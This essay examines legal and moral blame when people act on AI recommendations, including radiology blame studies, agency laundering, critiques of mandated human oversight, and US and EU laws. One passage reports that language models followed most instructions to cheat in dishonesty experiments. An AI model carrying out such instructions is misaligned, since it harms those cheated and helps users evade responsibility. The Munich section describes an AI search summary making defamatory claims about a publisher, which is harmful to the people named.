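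All four groups rated a doctor who followed the AI higher than one who gave the same dose against its advice, though some of the German differences are small enough to be due to chance. Among Americans in 2020, agreeing with the AI raised the rating by 1.22 points, while giving the standard dose raised it by only 0.68. In 2023, agreeing with the AI raised it by 0.42. This drop may not reflect a change in public opinion, because the two studies recruited participants differently and excluded different shares of them for failing checks.

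Tobia and colleagues concluded that doctors can reduce their liability risk by accepting standard advice from an AI. But all their scenarios included an AI, so the results can't show whether agreement protects doctors or disagreement harms them. A study of how people judge radiologists included a comparison group without AI. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes how more than 1,300 people judged a radiologist who missed a brain bleed or a cancer. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the share who sided against the radiologist.

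| What participants learned | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI missed it too, and 1% of the scans it clears are abnormal | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| The AI found it, but half of its alarms are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

When the AI had also missed the bleed, participants were not significantly less likely to side against the radiologist than when no AI was used. But with only about 130 people in each group, the study could have missed a modest benefit to the radiologist. When the AI had found the bleed, the share of participants who sided against the radiologist rose by about 17 percentage points, so evidence about the AI seems to help the patient's case more than the radiologist's.

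In every scenario of a follow-up study published in March 2026, the radiologist overruled the AI's correct alarm about a brain bleed. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* reports that 106 of 142 participants (75%) sided with the patient when the radiologist had read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, compared with 74 of 140 (53%) when the radiologist had also read it beforehand. According to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, the researchers did not examine the reasons. Participants may have valued the independent first opinion or just the extra reading. The medical news outlet AJMC (2026) notes that it is also unknown whether a second reading helps when the AI misses the bleed too.

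### The incentive to defer

If observers blame a person more for wrongly rejecting an AI's advice than for wrongly accepting it, operators can protect themselves by accepting advice they doubt. Grayson Baird, who worked on both radiology studies, told Penn State that the consequences of disagreeing with AI are too severe for radiologists. Patients then go through unnecessary tests and anxiety.

A short calculation shows how strong the incentive could be. Suppose the caseworker thinks there is a probability *p* that a recommendation to stop payments is wrong. She expects blame *A* if she wrongly accepts it and *R* if she wrongly rejects it. If she cared only about avoiding blame, she would reject the recommendation when *pA* is greater than (1 − *p*)*R*, which means when

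*p* > *R* / (*A* + *R*)

If both mistakes brought equal blame, she would reject any recommendation that was more likely wrong than right. With the blame figures for the brain bleed, 73 for wrongly rejecting and 50 for wrongly accepting, she would reject a recommendation only if she was at least 59% sure it was wrong. But if wrongly stopping a disabled person's income does three times as much harm as wrongly continuing it, she should reject a recommendation to stop it whenever she is more than 25% sure it is wrong. If she is between 25% and 59% sure, she protects herself from blame by approving a stop that she should refuse.

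The radiology figures only illustrate the point, since nobody has measured blame in benefits offices. The calculation also assumes that both mistakes are equally likely to be discovered. The incentive would be stronger in an office that reviews every override but few approvals, and weaker if claimants appeal. Tobia and colleagues add that the chance of harm matters as well as the chance of liability after harm occurs. A doctor who is confident that the advice would injure the patient should still reject it.

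In *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025), all ten doctors interviewed were concerned that relying on AI without thinking critically could amount to negligence. One was unsure how a record of accepting or rejecting the AI's advice would affect their liability. Another, quoted in the title of *It's still 100% on me* (2026), expected to bear full responsibility as the prescribing doctor. Ten interviews can't show whether fear of blame for following AI influences treatment more than fear of blame for rejecting it.

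### Using AI as cover

In another group of experiments, a person instructs a machine, the reverse of the caseworker's situation. These experiments test whether people use AI to avoid blame, including self-blame, for something they want to do anyway.

Köbis and colleagues ran 13 such experiments for *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, published in *Nature* in 2025. In two of them, participants saw ten rolls of a die and earned more for reporting higher numbers. When they reported the rolls themselves, 95% were honest. When they delegated the reports to a simple program, their honesty depended on how they instructed it:

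- About 75% were honest if they had to write a rule for each number.
- About 50% were honest if they chose example data to train the program.
- About 15% were honest if they only set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

The experiments had no group that used the same dial to instruct a human, so the vagueness of the instruction may matter more than whether a machine receives it. When participants wrote instructions in plain language, they asked humans and machines to cheat at similar rates in the die game. In a tax game, they wanted machines to declare 83% of their income and humans to declare 85%. One participant, quoted in Scientific American's *People Are More Likely to Cheat When They Use AI*, told the AI to do the right thing but added, "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad".

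The human and machine agents differed much more in how often they obeyed. The machines followed roughly 60% to 95% of the instructions to cheat fully, far more than the humans did. These were older models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so newer ones may behave differently.

Vague instructions may also lead observers to blame the user less. In the hacking stories, participants gave a blame rating of 87 to a user who ordered the crime and 50 to one who asked only for money. They had no reason to think the second user secretly hoped for a crime. A manager who tells a system to reduce spending on benefits, hoping it will cut corners, could receive the same leniency unless somebody can prove what the manager wanted.

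In the money-sharing experiment in Tontrup and Sprigman's *Strategic delegation of moral decisions to AI*, about 35% of participants involved ChatGPT, although doing so made the process much longer. These participants gave away less than the others, even though ChatGPT only passed on the code that the recipient needed to collect the money. Tontrup and Sprigman infer that involving ChatGPT eased their consciences. The difference is unlikely to be due to selfish people choosing the AI, since people with more generous attitudes were more likely to involve it.

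People may also persuade themselves that the machine deserves their trust. In *Trusting machines with morality*, Hüholt and Szech (2026) asked participants to choose between donating a mosquito net for one child and vitamin supplements for seven. Some could hand the decision to an AI and others to another participant. In the larger of their two experiments, 27.8% handed it to the AI and 18.3% to the human. Participants who could use the AI rated its ability to make such decisions slightly higher when the donation was real than when it was hypothetical (2.81 versus 2.63 on a five-point scale). Hüholt and Szech conclude that people adjust their beliefs about AI to justify giving up responsibility.

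That complicates the defence of honest mistake, since an operator may sincerely believe that a system is reliable partly because the belief is convenient.

### Why public intuition does not settle the law

Following an AI did little to reduce the blame observers placed on people who knew they were doing wrong, but it reduced blame more for doctors who made an honest judgement. Similarly, in law, an AI's advice can be evidence that a doctor was careful, but it doesn't entitle anyone to commit a crime such as hacking a bank.

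Studies differ on whether it matters that the adviser or helper was a machine. The punishment experiment found no difference. But Hüholt and Szech cite one study in which people were punished less for delegating a task that went badly if they had chosen a machine over a human, and another in which observers rewarded people less for delegating to a machine. These results may not contradict each other, because delegating a task is different from following advice.

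Public opinion has a legitimate role in these cases. Carro and Lagnado point out that courts often use common sense to decide what caused a harm, and Leib and colleagues point out that new laws need public support. Jurors may also work around a rule they dislike. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, some jurors learned of a rule under which a small change in the percentage of fault could make compensation jump. Few changed their findings because of the rule, but those who did tended to justify the change with a new argument unrelated to it.

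But some of the judgements in these experiments are poor guides to fault. A user is no less guilty because someone describes the software as two components, and no more guilty because the software can't pay. The jurors in the radiology cases also knew that the patient had a bleed, whereas the radiologist had to decide without knowing whether the alarm was false. Telling jurors that half of the alarms were false reduced the share who sided against the radiologist from 73% to 49%. A court can make sure that jurors hear such evidence, and their reaction without it deserves less weight.

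Even a stable and well-informed intuition could make a bad rule, because the law also affects how people behave. A rule that punished operators more for disagreeing with an AI than for deferring to it would lead them to approve recommendations they doubted.

Observers in these experiments never judged someone who risked a penalty for overriding the system. The results therefore can't show whether the public would be more forgiving than the law towards a case manager who had to stay within 1% of an algorithm's estimate.

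## How laws and organisations can design the oversight role

Courts usually examine an operator's job after something has gone wrong, but legislatures and employers can shape it beforehand by deciding what operators see, how long they have for each case and who answers for the result. If they do this badly, the operator can blame the machine and the organisation can blame the operator. In the benefits office, the caseworker could tell the disabled man that the system stopped his payments on the same day that the office's lawyer writes that the system only makes recommendations and the caseworker decided. Both statements are partly true, but neither the caseworker nor the office has admitted to making the decision.

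### Agency laundering and the moral crumple zone

People sometimes use a technical system to obscure their own responsibility, which prevents others from demanding an explanation. Rubel, Castro and Pham, in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, call this agency laundering and consider it a wrong in itself, apart from any harm the decision does. Unlike a responsibility gap, where nobody is responsible, agency laundering involves someone who is responsible, but the people affected by the decision can't find out who, or can't get an answer. Their examples include Uber's driver interfaces and algorithms used to evaluate schoolteachers.

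The caseworker launders her decision if she reads the man's letter, decides to stop his money, and then tells him that the computer stopped it. Managers who want to spend less on benefits can do the same on a larger scale by buying a system that recommends stopping more payments and presenting the savings as the result of better data. The caseworker can use the software without laundering her decision if she tells the man that the system flagged his file and that she then read his letter and found his reason inadequate, because this gives him a decision he can challenge.

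Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) describes how responsibility can shift from an automated system to a person who had little control over it. Elish calls this person a moral crumple zone because they absorb the blame and protect the system and the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver. Slate's *Why do blame humans when automation fails?* (2016) applies the idea to airline pilots, who are legally responsible for a flight even while software controls almost everything the aircraft does.

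One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve had stuck open, but the control panel showed only that a signal to close it had been sent, and the operators believed it was shut. The operators received much of the blame. They had made mistakes, but the panel had given them poor information about the valve's position, which was what they most needed to know.

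A person in this position can still be at fault. Rafaela Vasquez was not watching the road in Tempe, and Uber had also given her a job that people do badly. Distinguishing a crumple zone from ordinary carelessness depends on what the operator could have done with the information and time available.

Fixing one of these problems can make the other worse. If the office tells its caseworkers that they are fully responsible for every decision, they can no longer blame the machine. But if it also allows them only 20 seconds per file, they become a crumple zone, blamed for errors they had no time to catch. Telling them instead that the system decides protects them but lets people use the machine as an excuse for the decision. An organisation can avoid both problems by making operators responsible only for what they can control and recording who is responsible for the rest.

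### Whether required oversight makes matters worse

Many governments have responded to worries about algorithms by requiring a human to oversee them. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined about 40 such policies and found that people are generally unable to do the oversight expected of them, and that the requirement therefore makes flawed systems look acceptable. An agency can promise that a person will check the output and so adopt an algorithm it could not otherwise defend. When the algorithm fails, the agency and its supplier can blame that person.

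Berkman Klein Center's *The False Comfort of Human Oversight as an Antidote to A.I. Harm* (2021) quotes an article in which Green and a co-author extend the criticism of human oversight even to "meaningful" human involvement. Workload is part of the problem, and Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) quotes his remark that overseers are "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review. Even so, a human in the loop is quickly becoming the default safeguard in American government, according to Spatola's *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (2026).

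The reported 20-second checks of Lavender's lists and the 1% target at naviHealth fit Green's first point. Robodebt fits the second, because its income averaging had no legal basis. If an official had checked the arithmetic and signed every demand, the debts would still have been unlawful, and the scheme might have looked more respectable.

One reply is that most of the discouraging evidence comes from poorly designed oversight. People who have only a few seconds, can't see the evidence and are penalised for disagreeing will miss errors, but this doesn't show that they would miss them under better conditions. Another is that catching some errors requires a human reader. If the office removed the caseworker and kept the system, nobody would read the hospital letter.

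These replies answer a more extreme position than Green's, since he does not propose leaving algorithms unsupervised. He wants agencies to justify using an algorithm, produce evidence that their proposed oversight works, and submit both to public review before they start. Anyone who believes that better conditions would fix the problem should accept that burden of proof. Green's argument is therefore much stronger against treating an untested reviewer as a safeguard than against having a reviewer.

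### American laws against blaming the machine

Since AB 316 took effect on 1 January 2026, defendants in California civil cases may no longer argue that an AI system caused the harm by itself. The rule, *Civil Code section 1714.46*, applies to anyone who "developed, modified, or used" the AI, which on its face includes individual operators as well as companies. Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's office calls it a "simple but powerful guardrail" in *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025). The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted", which seems more accurate.

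The law is narrow because defendants keep their other defences. They can still bring evidence about what caused the harm, whether anyone could have foreseen it, and how far others were at fault. If the disabled man could sue in California, the system's supplier could not argue that the software had acted autonomously. But it could make the similar argument that nobody could have predicted this particular output. It could also blame the operator by arguing that the caseworker should have opened the letter.

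Under AB 316, the caseworker could not plead that the AI did it, but she could still argue that nobody had told her the system couldn't read scans, and that her employer and the supplier were more at fault than she was. The law doesn't make anyone liable without fault, and it doesn't apply to criminal trials.

Utah Code's *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which the legislature amended in 2026, contains a consumer protection rule that dates from 2024. Anyone accused of breaching the state's consumer statutes, normally a business, cannot argue in defence that generative AI made the statement, did the act or helped with it. A company in Air Canada's position could not escape those statutes by blaming its chatbot. But the rule covers only AI that simulates conversation with a consumer, so it does not apply to a program that recommends benefit decisions to officials. Utah Legislature's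 *S.B. 256* adds that a person sued for libel or slander cannot use generative AI's creation of the communication as a defence.

The Utah Code also has a criminal provision, *Commission of offense with aid of generative artificial intelligence* (2024), under which a person may be guilty of an offence if they commit it with the help of generative AI or intentionally cause the AI to commit it. It mainly covers people who use AI as a tool. A person who follows an AI's instruction is still guilty only if they meet every element of the offence, including the mental element, so the passer-by who hands in a sealed form without knowing what it contains remains innocent.

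### The Munich ruling on Google's AI Overviews

A German court has gone further by treating an AI system's words as those of the company that runs it. In January 2026, Google's search box suggested adding the German word for "scam" to searches for a Munich publisher. People who ran that search saw an AI-written summary that began by confirming the suspicion of a scam. It linked the publisher to unrelated firms, and the first source it cited did not mention the publisher. In LG München I (2026), decided on 28 May, the court ordered Google not to repeat most of the claims about the publisher and its subsidiary, with fines of up to €250,000 for each violation.

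Vetrugno's *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (2026) explains that German courts normally hold a search engine liable for other people's content only after someone has notified it of an obvious violation. The Munich judges refused to apply that rule, reasoning that the summary had its own wording and structure and contained claims found in none of its sources (PPC Land, *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*, 2026). No other website had made those claims, so the publishers would otherwise have had nobody to sue.

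Google replied that users can follow the links and check. The judges held that whoever makes a statement doesn't escape liability just because others could disprove it by further research. They added that the summaries would be much less useful if users had to check every link themselves. The same applies to an office that buys software to save its staff time and then defends a mistake by saying the staff should have checked everything, since the software would have saved very little time if they had.

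The ruling is weaker evidence about blame. German law allows an injunction of this kind without proof of fault, so the judges did not have to decide whether anyone at Google had been careless. The ruling also concerned members of the public, who have no duty to check a search result, whereas checking is part of the caseworker's job.

The ruling may also not last. It is a preliminary order from a court of first instance, and Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026) reports that Google planned to appeal. German courts are also less united behind the Munich position than Vetrugno suggests. A Frankfurt court accepted such liability in principle but dismissed the claim because the summary was not false. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) describes a Berlin decision of 1 June that rejected trademark and unfair-competition claims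 on the ground that users understand these texts as summaries of other people's websites. The Federal Court of Justice may settle the matter, since a court in Hamm has allowed an appeal to it in a related case.

### European rules about the people who check

*Article 14* of the European Union's AI Act requires providers, the companies that develop high-risk AI systems or sell them under their own name, to design those systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret and override its output, stop it, and "remain aware" of automation bias.

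Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use these systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, according to Compliance Kit's *Human Oversight (Article 14 EU AI Act)*. This division of duties matters because a provider can build an override button but can't prevent an employer from punishing those who press it. Awareness of automation bias is a modest goal, because a caseworker may know that people trust software too much and still have no time to open the letter.

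For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, Article 14 requires two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. The second check helps only if the two people rely on different evidence, and the line-up in Robert Williams's case did not provide any. Lawmakers can waive the requirement for police and border control where they consider it disproportionate, although a false match can do great harm there.

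None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union postponed them through an amending law, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), citing delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and essential services, which would include the caseworker's, and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. Under the amendment, organisations also no longer have to ensure that staff understand AI, but only to take measures to support that understanding. The Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military purposes, so it would not regulate a targeting system.

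The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 deals with the pressure that Article 14 leaves out. Platforms such as food delivery companies must have enough people to oversee their automated decisions, and those people need the authority to override them. The directive protects these overseers from dismissal, discipline and other adverse treatment for doing that job. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. The protection doesn't cover a courier who ignores the app's time limit, but other parts of the directive require a human to decide on closing a courier's account and bar platforms from using automated systems in ways that put undue pressure on workers.

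| Rule | Whom it binds | Main effect | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, AB 316 | Civil defendants who developed, modified or used AI | No defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| Utah, consumer rule | Anyone accused of breaching the state's consumer statutes | No defence that conversational AI did it | In force |
| Munich injunction | Google | No repetition of specified false claims about two publishers | Preliminary; Google said it would appeal |
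| AI Act, Article 14 | Providers of high-risk systems | Systems that people can oversee and override | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Organisations that use high-risk systems | Overseers with competence, training and authority | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Platform Work Directive | Member states and, through their laws, digital labour platforms | Protection for staff who override automated decisions | Deadline for national laws was 2 December 2026 |

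Only the directive expressly protects a person who overrides the machine, and it would not help a caseworker in a benefits office. An employer can give its staff the same protection without waiting for a statute.

### What operators need to see

The knowledge test depends on what operators knew and should have found out, so the screen should show the evidence for a recommendation and the system's error rate in similar cases. In the earlier example, the system is wrong in about 5% of files overall, but in 60% of those that contain an important scanned letter. Showing "95% accurate" above the man's file doesn't help the caseworker judge his case. She needs a notice that the file contains a scanned letter the system can't read, and that most recommendations to stop payments in such files have been wrong.

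The office could go further and hide the recommendation until she has read the letter and recorded her own view. Her judgement would then be less likely to repeat the system's error. This takes longer, so it makes most sense for files the system handles poorly.

Employers can misuse disclosure to protect themselves. A permanent banner stating that AI makes mistakes doesn't help anyone identify which output to doubt. A long manual may be worse. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* predicts that, when a system does harm, it will matter how far the overseer followed the provider's instructions. If those instructions require a thorough check of every file and the employer allows 20 seconds per file, the overseer cannot follow them. Whoever writes the instructions should have to show that a trained person can follow them in the time available.

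### Acts that no output can authorise

An organisation should list the manifestly illegal acts that staff must refuse, whatever the system recommends. The benefits office's list would include stopping a payment without considering the claimant's reason, and an army's would include firing on people who have surrendered. The list should be short enough to remember. Staff should also know that it isn't complete, or they may assume that anything missing from it is permitted.

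Such a list would not have helped the gunner whose screen labelled a bus full of civilians as a military vehicle, or the passengers, because the gunner couldn't see that the label was false. But an organisation can turn some hidden errors of fact into visible breaches of procedure. If the army forbids any strike without a second, independent source, the gunner only needs to see that the field for the second source is empty, not to know who is on the bus. Similarly, the office can forbid a stop while a document in the file is unopened, and the software can block the button until the operator opens it.

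Rules of this kind remove an excuse for operators, since anyone who fires with the field empty has ignored something obvious. They also make it easier to refuse, because a gunner can point to a missing entry instead of having to argue that a target looks suspicious. But people can fill in a field without doing the work behind it, as the Detroit detective did with the line-up, so somebody has to inspect a sample of the second sources.

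### Time, power to stop and protection from reprisal

The law seldom treats fear of dismissal as duress, so an operator who approves a wrongful act to keep her job may still be guilty. Removing the pressure to approve it is better than arguing afterwards about how much that pressure should reduce her sentence.

An operator needs enough time to read the evidence, and what happens if that time runs out should depend on which mistake would do more harm. In a benefits office, that means payments continue until someone decides to stop them, but for a missile defence system, waiting may be the more dangerous default. The operator also needs to be able to halt a whole category of cases if she notices a pattern of bad recommendations, because overriding them one at a time leaves the next claimant exposed.

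Overrides should not lower the operator's performance score. If an office audits every override but hardly any approvals, she has an incentive to defer, as described earlier, so the office should audit both at similar rates. It can ask her to explain each override in a sentence, provided that she must also explain approvals in doubtful files. If her employer dismisses her soon after a series of overrides, it should have to prove that it had another reason.

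The employer shouldn't protect every override, since a caseworker might override the system out of prejudice or to help a friend. It should protect overrides made in good faith, including mistaken ones, and treat a pattern of biased decisions as it would if no software were involved.

### Naming whoever ordered reliance on the system

Most AI instructions reach staff whom a person has told to rely on them. The office should keep a signed and dated order that names this person and states which decisions the system may recommend, the error rates known at the time, the number of cases each reviewer must handle, and when the order expires. British banks already follow a similar rule, which requires them to assign important responsibilities to named senior managers.

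With such an order, a court trying the caseworker wouldn't have to guess what her managers meant. It could also see that the manager who signed had accepted a known number of errors in a single decision, while the caseworker came across them one at a time. The order also makes laundering harder, because the man can find out who decided to rely on the system.

An organisation could still name a junior project manager as its scapegoat, which would shift the blame one level above the operator to someone who also lacks control. The named person should therefore control the budget for reviewers and have the power to withdraw the system. If they lack either power, the order should name whoever has it.

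### How many cases one person can check

A reviewer who spends 20 seconds on each file gets through 1,440 files in eight hours. If a proper check takes five minutes, she can do only 96 in that time, and the office would need 15 reviewers to check all 1,440. An office that employs only one has in effect decided that most files will not be properly checked.

It has better options than hiring 14 more people or pretending that the 20 seconds are enough. Assume again that 5% of files contain an important letter, that the system is wrong in 60% of those and 2% of the others, and that a five-minute check always reveals an error while a glance never does. The day's 1,440 files then contain about 71 errors:

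| Arrangement | Reviewers needed | Errors caught, out of 71 |
|---|---|---|
| A 20-second look at every file | 1 | 0 |
| A five-minute check of the 72 files with letters, and nothing for the rest | 1 | 43 |
| A five-minute check of the 72 files with letters, and a 20-second look at the rest | 2 | 43 |
| A five-minute check of every file | 15 | 71 |

The 72 files with letters take one person six hours. Glancing at the other 1,368 takes another 7.6 hours, catches nothing, and only adds a human name to each decision. This is a good example of what Green and Elish warn about, since the office can tell the public that a person reviewed every case and can tell a court which person it was.

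The second arrangement is more honest, but it still lets about 27 errors through, and whoever approved the arrangement is responsible for them. Where the law requires an official to make each decision, as it does in many countries, the office can't leave most decisions to software just because checking is expensive. It has to pay for the checks or slow down. Even where the law allows software to decide, the 27 people affected by the errors need a quick way to appeal and should keep their money in the meantime.

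Real offices won't know these figures so precisely, and a 20-second look may catch some obvious mistakes. Offices can test how many it catches.

### Testing reviewers with planted errors

Airport security software inserts pictures of fake weapons into the X-ray images of real bags to test whether screeners notice them. A benefits office could test its reviewers in the same way, by adding invented claimants with wrong recommendations to the day's files and counting how many of those recommendations the reviewers reject. No real person loses money if a reviewer misses one.

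If a group of reviewers catches 30 of 100 planted errors, the best estimate of their detection rate is 30%. The usual approximation for the margin of error is

1.96 × √[*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*]

where *p* is the share caught and *n* is the number planted. With *p* = 0.3 and *n* = 100, this is about 0.09, so the true rate probably lies between 21% and 39%. If the system errs in 5% of cases, reviewers who catch 30% of its errors reduce the rate only to about 3.5%.

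The result also helps to estimate how many errors the reviewers missed. If they caught 36 real errors last month at a detection rate of 30%, there were probably about 120 in total, and about 84 took effect. Using the range for the detection rate, the total could be from 92 to 171. An office that knew only about the 36 might have thought its reviewers were doing well.

The planted errors must be about as hard to spot as the real ones, or the estimate is useless. Planting too many also makes reviewers more alert than usual, which inflates the share they catch. The office should plant some correct recommendations as well, because a reviewer who rejects everything would catch all 100 errors. It should use the results to assess how the job is set up before it judges individual reviewers. If nearly all reviewers miss the same kind of error, the cause is probably the screen or the workload.

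Managers may be legally safer if they don't run such tests. Once they learn that reviewers miss 70% of errors, they can no longer say that they trusted the review, and continuing as before may be reckless. Regulators could remove this advantage by making testing compulsory, so that a manager who avoided it would already be in breach. Compulsory tests would also be a concrete way to meet Green's demand for evidence that oversight works, and the office could publish the detection rate next to its claim that humans check every decision.

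### Loosening review in stages

An organisation could also reduce human review on a fixed schedule as it gains experience with a system. For example, a company could run a pilot programme in which an AI system prescribes acne creams only from a short list. A physician would approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, review decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then check a weekly sample.

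In this arrangement, the list would limit what a bad output can do, much like a list of forbidden acts, and the schedule would make clear when a physician can prevent a mistake and when they can only discover it later. After the 100th patient, nobody could reasonably blame a physician for failing to stop a particular prescription, so the company couldn't use physicians as a crumple zone.

Even if the physicians could recognise every error and found none among the first 100 patients, the true error rate could still be about 3%. After 500 patients without an error, it could be about 0.6%. If physicians caught only 30% of errors, as in the example above, the error rate could be almost 10% after 100 patients with no detected errors. Weekly samples may also be slow to reveal a problem, because if 1% of prescriptions are wrong, a sample of 20 has only an 18% chance of including an error.

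That schedule may be acceptable for acne creams. A regulator should want more before using it for medicines that can kill: more patients in each stage, tests with planted errors showing that the physicians notice mistakes, and a rule that restores full review if the error rate rises. Patient numbers alone are a weak reason to loosen review, because they rise the longer the system runs, however poorly anyone checks it.

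### Costs and objections

All of these measures cost money and can cause harmful delays. An office that spends five minutes on every file may leave new claimants waiting for their first payment. This is a reason to concentrate checks on files where errors are common or would do severe harm, and to hold the named manager, who controls the staffing, responsible for that choice.

Better design makes operators easier to convict in some cases, and they might object to it for that reason. A caseworker has hardly any excuse for approving the stop if she sees a warning about the unread letter, has time to open it and risks nothing by refusing. But she is also far less likely to do wrong by accident, and her employer can't blame her for errors it gave her no chance to catch.

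A deeper objection is that human oversight may stop working as AI improves. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight* points out that people trust accurate systems more and notice fewer of their failures, which makes more capable systems harder to supervise. Rarer errors are also harder to find, and a reviewer who is less accurate than the system in every kind of case will do more harm than good by overriding it. An office could tell when it has reached that point by planting errors in the system's recommendations and counting both the errors its reviewers miss and the correct recommendations they reject.

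If a reviewer would be there only for appearances, keeping the role is the worst choice. The organisation should remove it, say openly that software makes the decision where the law allows this, and compensate people for errors without requiring them to prove that anyone was careless. This would end a job that consisted mainly of taking the blame and shielding the organisation. Some people will still want a human to decide whether they lose their income, even if the human makes more mistakes than the software. A legislature can reasonably grant that wish, but it then has to pay for reviewers who have time to read each case.
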